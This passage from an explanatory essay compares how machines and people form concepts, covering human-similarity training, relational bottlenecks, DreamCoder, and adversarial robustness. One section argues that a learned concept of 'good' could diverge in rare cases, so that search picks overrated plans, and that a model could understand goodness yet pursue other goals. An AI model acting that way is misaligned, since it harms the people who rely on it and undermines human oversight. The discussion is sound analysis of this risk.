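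The test is more demanding for the natural abstraction hypothesis than for the convergent hypothesis, which says only that learners may diverge. Wide agreement would make that warning less important but wouldn't refute it. The existing evidence seems to favour the convergent hypothesis slightly, since changing only a network's task changed how well it matched people. But those networks had narrow tasks, and more general learners may behave differently.

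### A machine's concept of "good"

The difference would matter most if people relied on a machine's idea of what is good. According to the post, some people see Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, as evidence that training can find a general and perhaps natural abstraction of goodness. If they are right, a capable learner that studied people would understand "good" much as people do, and giving it important decisions would be less dangerous. If the abstraction is only convergent, the machine could have a different concept even if it agreed with people in nearly every familiar case.

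Even rare disagreements could matter a great deal. Suppose a machine judges plans as people would, except that it greatly overrates one in 10,000. Someone who checks a hundred plans at random will probably find no mistakes. But if the machine searches a million plans for the best one, about a hundred will be overrated. If those mistakes are large enough, it will almost certainly choose an overrated plan. The post's author is therefore wary of heavy reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to do whatever earns the most reward, and of handing control to AI systems. The author doesn't claim to know which hypothesis is true of "good".

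A commenter sympathetic to natural abstractions guessed that "good", as people understand it, isn't one of them. Another argued that moral instincts evolved because people are intelligent primates who cooperate in large groups of mostly unrelated members. Human cultures might then share a concept of "good" that an intelligent species organised like ants would lack. A third objected that instincts and concepts are different, since people understand both selfishness and unselfishness without being wholly either.

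That objection also applies to machines. Learning what people call good helps a model predict human writing, just as learning the other player's categories helps in the shared game. But the model could have an accurate concept of goodness and still pursue something else. One commenter asked how anyone could detect a difference between the machine's concept and the human one before trusting the machine with important decisions. Checking its answers to ordinary moral questions wouldn't be enough, since both hypotheses predict agreement there. Researchers could instead have the machine search for the actions it rates most highly and ask people to judge them, although the most unusual plans may be the hardest to assess.

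## Experiments that change how machines form concepts

A network's concepts depend partly on its training data, its task and its design, and researchers can change all three. Some have borrowed ideas from psychology and neuroscience, for example by training networks on people's judgements of similarity or by restricting what one part of a network passes to another. If favouring some groupings over others helps people with new cases, a network that favours similar groupings should need fewer examples and perform better when conditions change.

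### Copying human judgements of similarity

When shown a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out, but most image networks pick the cat, according to *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025). The networks rely more on superficial features such as background colour and texture. Training them on human choices should correct this, but the largest collection of such choices covers only a few thousand pictures. A powerful network trained directly on so few pictures soon fits them too closely and forgets much of what it had learned.

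In *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*, Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues got round this problem in three steps.

1. They took a large network that had learned from captioned pictures, froze its weights, and trained a small extra layer to adjust its representations. Its agreement with human choices rose from 44% to 62%, close to the limit of about 67% that people's own disagreements set.

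2. This adjusted network, the teacher, answered ten million odd-one-out questions about a much larger set of photographs. It gave a probability for each possible answer, so that questions people would find hard remained uncertain.

3. Other networks, the students, learned to match those probabilities. A penalty for changing their weights too much helped them keep what they already knew.

For each question, a student's error was

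Σ p × log₂(p / q)

where p is the teacher's probability for an answer, q is the student's, and the sum runs over the three answers. Suppose the teacher gives the starfish 0.8, the cat 0.15 and the fox 0.05. A student that gives them 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 has an error of 1.2 bits. If it shifts to 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the error falls to about 0.13.

The researchers then asked 473 people new questions. Some questions compared three very different things, some compared three things of the same kind, and some included two things of one kind and one of another. As a control, the researchers also trained students on a version of the teacher that had never learned from human choices. The table gives the range of agreement with people across seven networks.

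| Pictures | Original networks | Control | Full method | Agreement among people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three different kinds | 35–57% | 49–59% | 66–69% | 62% |
| All of one kind | 41–63% | 55–60% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two of one kind, one of another | 70–94% | 88–93% | 93–94% | 89% |

Networks could score higher than people because the researchers compared every answer with the majority's, and individuals often disagree with the majority. The human data made the most difference to questions about very different things. Before training on these data, for example, one network represented lizards much like some plants and fruits, probably because of similar textures, colours or backgrounds. Afterwards it represented them more like other animals.

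The students also became better at learning new categories. Given one labelled picture per category, they improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset, and one network's accuracy on pet breeds rose to 2.7 times its earlier level. On photographs chosen because they fool networks, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. However, these figures compare each network with its earlier version, so some of the gain may have come from the teacher's general knowledge.

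Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested networks trained on an existing set of photographs designed to reflect what people encounter. These networks usually matched human choices less well than networks trained on a standard set. The researchers suspect this was because the standard set had more categories, 1,000 compared with 565.

The method also assumes that the similarity between two pictures doesn't depend on what a person is doing. But the landscapers grouped trees by use, then drew on biology to answer other questions. A network trained on average judgements will learn the similarities most people notice when they have no particular purpose, and may miss those that matter for a job.

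### Why unlike minds can also learn quickly

A network doesn't have to resemble people to learn from a few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, explain this with a teacher who can see a new object and a student who can't. The teacher can only answer questions such as whether the object is more like a kettle or a dog. The student interprets each answer using its own sense of similarity, which disagrees with the teacher's on a proportion ε of comparisons. Each answer then gives the student

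1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information.

| Comparisons on which they disagree | Useful bits per answer | Answers needed per useful bit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.53 | 1.9 |
| 30% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 70% | 0.12 | 8.4 |
| 90% | 0.53 | 1.9 |

A student that disagrees 90% of the time can learn as quickly as one that disagrees 10% of the time, if it knows to reverse the answers. The theory therefore predicts that networks with high or low similarity to people will learn better from few examples than networks with moderate similarity.

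Sucholutsky and Griffiths tested this on 491 image networks, using more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. They found the predicted pattern, even after allowing for each network's accuracy on its original task. The networks most like people also did better on misleading photographs and on unfamiliar kinds of picture, such as sketches.

The theory's explanation is more convincing for the human-like networks than for the others. Under the theory, the least human-like networks would have to get most comparisons backwards, for example by representing a dog as more similar to a lorry than to a wolf, and it is hard to see why training on photographs would produce such a network. Perhaps these networks did well because they used features that people don't, such as the invisible patterns in photographs of cats and dogs. The study also compared existing networks, which differed in many other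 ways. Muttenthaler and colleagues changed how human-like each network was, so their results are better evidence that the similarity itself helps.

### Concepts before values

A machine that acts for people could also misunderstand what they want if it misunderstands their concepts. Rane, Bruna and colleagues (2024), in *Concept Alignment*, give the example of a young child and an adult sharing juice. The child thinks a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. The child and the adult may both want equal shares but disagree about which division is fair. Rane and colleagues therefore argue that researchers can't give a machine human values unless it also shares the concepts in which people express them.

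*Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) analyses the problem for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what someone wants from what they do. It shows that a machine can make systematic mistakes about a person's values if it ignores differences between its concepts and theirs.

For example, a woman walks home by the road although cutting through a gap in a hedge would save her ten minutes. A machine initially assigns equal probability to her being in a hurry and her enjoying the walk. It assigns a 5% probability to her taking the road if she is in a hurry, and 95% if she enjoys walking.

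| What the machine assumes about the gap | Probability that she enjoys the walk |
|---|---|
| She knows about it | 95% |
| There is an even chance that she knows about it | 65% |
| She doesn't know about it | 50% |

If she has never noticed the gap, the first machine has drawn a confident conclusion from no evidence. Watching her take the road a second time would raise its confidence to 99.7%, so more observations of the same kind make the mistake worse. Machines probably have many chances to make this mistake, because the maze experiments found that people leave obstacles out of their plans when those obstacles don't seem to matter.

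Rane and colleagues propose that the machine should infer a person's concepts and values together. In their approach, values depend on concepts, but the machine can learn both at once from the same behaviour. A simple machine may not need human concepts. A thermostat can keep a room comfortable without a concept of comfort, because its designers have already decided what it should do in every situation it will meet. The argument that machines need human concepts is stronger for those that have to interpret new situations themselves. Even then, a machine that understands a value may not act on it, as the debate about a machine's concept of "good" showed.

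### Passing on only relations

People can often recognise a pattern in objects they have never seen before. The sequence dog, cat, dog has the same pattern as plane, car, plane, although the objects have little in common. *The Relational Bottleneck as an Inductive Bias for Efficient Abstraction* (Webb, Frankland and colleagues, 2023) reviews networks that learn such patterns because the part that processes the objects passes on only how they relate to one another.

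One of these networks, CoRelNet, compares every pair of objects and passes on a table of similarities. If identical objects have a similarity of 1 and different ones a similarity of 0, both sequences produce the same table:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Third | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The part of the network that makes the decision gets no information about whether the first object was a dog or a plane, so if it learns to use this table, it can do the same for any new objects that the first part of the network can tell apart.

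The Emergent Symbol Binding Network applies the same principle using a memory. In one experiment, researchers taught it and several other networks rules about which objects in a sequence were identical. Most of the networks did well when all 100 objects appeared in training, but only the network with the bottleneck did well when it trained on five and was tested on the other 95. Similar networks with a memory but no bottleneck needed about ten times as much training on relational tasks. The bottleneck network also learned to count objects faster than the alternatives. Once it had learned the numbers up to about five, it learned larger ones quickly, much as children do.

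This is a strong inductive bias, and it limits what a network can learn. A network that receives only the table can't learn that dogs bark, because the table doesn't identify which objects are dogs. The network would need to get that information another way. Networks can also learn abstract relations without the bottleneck. Webb and colleagues note that large language models can solve some analogy problems as well as college students, but only after training on far more text than a person encounters in a lifetime. The bottleneck's main advantage is therefore that it lets a network learn from less data.

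### Controlling a network with small concept codes

The brain also seems to keep fewer dimensions when it learns a simple category. *A neural network for modeling human concept formation, understanding and communication* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents CATS Net, which represents each category of picture with just 20 numbers. One part of the network turns these numbers into multipliers, or gates, for a picture's features, and another part uses the gated features to decide whether the picture belongs to the category.

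Suppose a picture scores 2 for fur and 3 for roundness. If the code for "apple" produces gates of 0.1 and 1, the fur score falls to 0.2 and the roundness score stays at 3. The code for "rabbit" might do the reverse. The same network can therefore judge the same picture differently depending on the code it receives.

During training, the network alternated between adjusting its weights and adjusting the codes. It learned codes for 1,000 categories, and its accuracy on new photographs ranged from 86% to 100%, where guessing would give 50%. Guo and colleagues also tried giving each category a fixed random code. This lowered average accuracy by only about two percentage points, because the network could learn to compensate. When they made the network much shallower, accuracy with random codes fell from 94% to 79%, while accuracy with learned codes was still 95%. Codes that suit the categories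 therefore matter more for a small network than for a large one, and a brain with limited resources might benefit from organised codes for the same reason.

The codes can also carry a concept from one network to another. In 100 trials, a teacher network learned 100 categories and a student network learned all but one. The two networks developed different codes, so the researchers trained a third network to translate between them. When given the translated code for the category it had not learned, such as apples, the student classified pictures correctly 73% of the time without further training.

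The part of the student that extracted features had already learned from other photographs, so it may have been able to detect much of what distinguishes an apple. People had also chosen all the categories, so CATS Net learned codes for human groupings rather than forming its own. Its concept codes correlated only weakly with activity in the human visual cortex, at 0.04, although noise in the recordings would limit even a perfect model to about 0.25. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that the design mainly suits things people can see, and that concepts such as justice would be harder.

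### Building a library from solved problems

People who worked out the rules of the magic eggs stored a useful piece of a rule and built on it. Engineers have given machines a similar ability by representing concepts as short computer programs. Parab describes an early example from 2015, when Brenden Lake and colleagues represented handwritten characters as programs for drawing strokes. Their model could learn a new character from one example about as well as people, but the researchers had supplied its basic parts.

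In 2021 Kevin Ellis and colleagues presented DreamCoder, which adds to its own stock of parts by repeating three steps:

1. It searches for programs that solve the problems it has been set, starting with the most likely ones.

2. It looks for pieces that recur in its solutions, and adds a piece to its library if this makes the library and the solutions shorter in total.

3. It trains a neural network to predict which parts of the library a problem will need. The network learns from solved problems and from new ones that DreamCoder makes by running random programs, and it then guides the next search.

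A drawing task shows how the second step works. Suppose DreamCoder has found these programs for a triangle, a square and a hexagon:

- repeat 3 (forward 1, turn 360 / 3)
- repeat 4 (forward 1, turn 360 / 4)
- repeat 6 (forward 1, turn 360 / 6)

If each word, number and division sign counts as one symbol, each of the three programs has eight symbols, for a total of 24. The programs differ only in one number, so DreamCoder could define "polygon n" as "repeat n (forward 1, turn 360 / n)". The definition takes eight symbols and each drawing then takes two, such as "polygon 3", so the total falls to 8 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 14. With only one drawing, the definition would have increased the total from eight to ten, so DreamCoder would not have kept it.

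As with the eggs, a stored piece also shortens the next search. The ten symbols "repeat", "forward", "turn", "/", 1, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 360 can form 100 million sequences of eight symbols, one of which draws an octagon. After "polygon" is added to the list, the two symbols "polygon 8" draw the octagon, and there are only 121 two-symbol sequences to search.

Ellis and colleagues reported much larger reductions in search time. DreamCoder found a program for sorting a list of numbers in less than ten minutes. The program would have needed 32 operations if written in the functions DreamCoder began with, and the researchers estimated that finding it without the library would have taken more than 10⁷² years. DreamCoder also rediscovered most of a set of 60 physical laws and formulas. Versions without the library or without the neural guide solved fewer problems.

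A library like this gains nothing from storing a grouping that never recurs, such as five objects drawn from a hat. If many problems required the same five objects, however, it would store them as a unit because that would shorten the solutions. The grouping would then be use-based, like the jury. The library's concepts therefore depend heavily on which problems people set.

Later systems have made the approach faster and combined it with language models. In 2023 Matthew Bowers and colleagues presented Stitch, which finds recurring pieces at least a thousand times faster than DreamCoder. Babble, from the same year, can use facts its designers supply, such as 90 = 360 / 4, to treat "turn 90" and "turn 360 / 4" as the same instruction. LILO, which Gabriel Grand and colleagues presented in 2024, has a language model write programs, uses Stitch to compress them, and then has the model name and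 describe each new function. The descriptions helped the model use the functions in later problems.

In 2025 Eric Pang applied the idea to the ARC puzzles. His system had the language model Grok 4 write programs and kept the promising ones in a library for later puzzles. It solved 77% of the original type of puzzle, compared with about 67% for Grok 4 alone. The system also made repeated attempts at each puzzle, so the library may account for only part of the improvement. The newer models that score close to the maximum don't use a purpose-built library.

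### Seeing at several scales

A person walking towards a dog sees it at many sizes, through eyes that constantly make small movements, and still recognizes it as a dog. In 2024 Stanislav Fort and Balaji Lakshminarayanan tried to give an image network similar experience. They showed it several versions of each picture at once, from sharp to very coarse, with random noise and small shifts. The network also combined predictions from several of its layers so that no single layer dominated.

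A change to a few fine details should affect such a network less, because the coarse versions blur those details away. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested it with a standard set of attacks that could change each pixel's brightness by up to 8 steps out of 255. Under these attacks, it sorted about 72% of photographs correctly into ten categories, close to the best results at the time, although it hadn't trained on attacked pictures. When the researchers changed pictures to make the network classify them as a different object, the changes often looked like that object to people too. This suggested that the network's categories had become more like people's, and the post proposing the convergent abstraction hypothesis used the result as an example.

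Later that year, Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr showed that the network was much less robust than it had seemed. Attacks usually calculate which small change to each pixel will do the most harm. The random noise and the method of combining guesses made this calculation unreliable, so the standard attacks failed even though harmful changes existed. Zhang and colleagues used techniques that work around these obstacles, including averaging the calculation over many random versions of a picture. Accuracy under attack fell from 62% to no more than 11% for the ten-category version they tested, and from 48% to no more than 14% for the version with a hundred categories.

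The pictures that looked right to people were therefore poor evidence that the network had a human concept of a dog. It could fail in many other ways that the first attacks hadn't revealed. Processing images at several scales may still be useful, but this experiment doesn't show that it makes a network's categories robust.

### The case against copying people

In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argued that building human knowledge into machines usually fails in the long run. Researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and vision had tried it, and their systems often improved at first. But general methods that could use more computing power, especially search and learning, eventually overtook them. Sutton thought the contents of minds were too complex to build in by hand, and that machines should be able to make discoveries for themselves.

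In one of the clearest tests, David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind in 2017 compared two Go-playing networks, one trained on expert human games and the other only by playing against itself. The first was better at predicting human experts' moves, but the second was the stronger player after about a day of training. AlphaGo Zero, a system trained by self-play alone, later won 100 games to none against the version of AlphaGo that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

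The amount of data also matters, because a bias that helps when examples are scarce can become a hindrance when there are plenty, as with the estimates of dogs' weights. Many image networks have a built-in assumption that neighbouring pixels belong together. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested transformers, which make much less use of this assumption. The transformers were less accurate than comparable networks with the assumption after training on about 1.3 million pictures, but more accurate after training on about 300 million.

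Sutton's argument counts more against some of these designs than others. The relational bottleneck and training on human similarity both give a network something it might eventually learn from more data. DreamCoder relies on search and learning, and forms most of its concepts itself. Language models are harder to classify because they use enormous amounts of computing power but also learn from a vast amount of human writing, as Sutton acknowledged in a 2025 interview. The roboticist Rodney Brooks objected in 2019 that the successful general methods also contain much human design, including the assumption about neighbouring pixels.

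Chess and Go suit Sutton's approach unusually well because the rules determine who has won and a computer can easily play millions of practice games. Much the same is true of programs that a computer can test and proofs that it can check. In such tasks, an unfamiliar concept that leads to a correct answer is an advantage. Rane and colleagues accept this, and mention a successful AlphaGo move that its opponent said no human would have made.

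Human concepts matter more when people decide what counts as correct. If someone asks a robot to clear away the toys, the correct grouping is the one that person has in mind, and the robot won't find it by playing against itself. Copying people is also more promising when examples are scarce, as when a network has to recognise a rare animal from one photograph.

Some tasks have features of both. Whether a medical scan shows a disease doesn't depend on what doctors think, but if the disease is rare, there may be only a few examples. Doctors' sense of which scans are alike could help a network at first. If many more scans with confirmed diagnoses became available, relying on that sense might keep the network from using a pattern that doctors had missed.

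### Teaching people what a machine has found

A machine's unfamiliar concepts are more useful if people can learn them. In a study published in 2025, Lisa Schut and colleagues tested this with AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo Zero that also learned chess by playing against itself. Earlier work had found that AlphaZero represents many concepts human players use, such as king safety. Schut and colleagues looked for concepts that people didn't already have.

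Researchers looked for patterns of activity that separated positions in AlphaZero's preferred line of play from positions in a worse line. To check that a concept could be taught, they gave examples of it to an earlier version of AlphaZero and kept the concept only if that version's choices improved. The concept also had to fit AlphaZero's games better than human games, as a check that it was new.

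Four leading grandmasters first tried to find the best moves in positions that illustrated the concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's moves in those positions and tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than they had on the first set. The concepts had no names, so the players had to work out from examples what the positions had in common.

This is evidence that experts can learn from a machine abstractions that no person is known to have formed. But four players are too few to rule out other explanations. They may have become used to the kind of puzzle, or guessed that the best move would be one they would normally reject. The first filter also favoured concepts that are easy to learn from examples, so the experiment provides little evidence of whether people could learn the concepts that filter removed.

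Records of professional Go suggest that people can learn from machines on a larger scale. In 2023 Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves professionals made between 1950 and 2021. The players' decisions improved markedly after AlphaGo defeated Lee Sedol in 2016, and they also made more moves that had not appeared in earlier games. Some of this change could come from memorised openings, which researchers could rule out only by testing the players on unfamiliar positions.
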